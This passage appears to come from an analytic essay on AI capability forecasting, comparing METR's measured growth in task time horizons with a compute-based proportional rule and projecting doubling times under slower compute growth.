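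Time horizons have since grown much faster than the trend behind this forecast. If they had kept doubling every seven months, they would have risen from one hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, though on harder tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. If the current doubling time of about 3.6 months holds, models will complete one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) in 50% of attempts by autumn 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins.

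The slowdown is therefore still untested, but the proportional rule already looks doubtful. Time horizons are doubling almost twice as fast as before, while METR found that compute growth at Anthropic had not sped up. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the difference, because its first increases took little compute. AI assistance with research, which Whitfill and colleagues excluded by assumption, may explain more of it.

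Slower compute growth could still matter a great deal once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training. If the proportional rule holds from now on and yearly compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold, time horizons would double about every 15 months starting from the current pace, or about every 29 months starting from the older trend.
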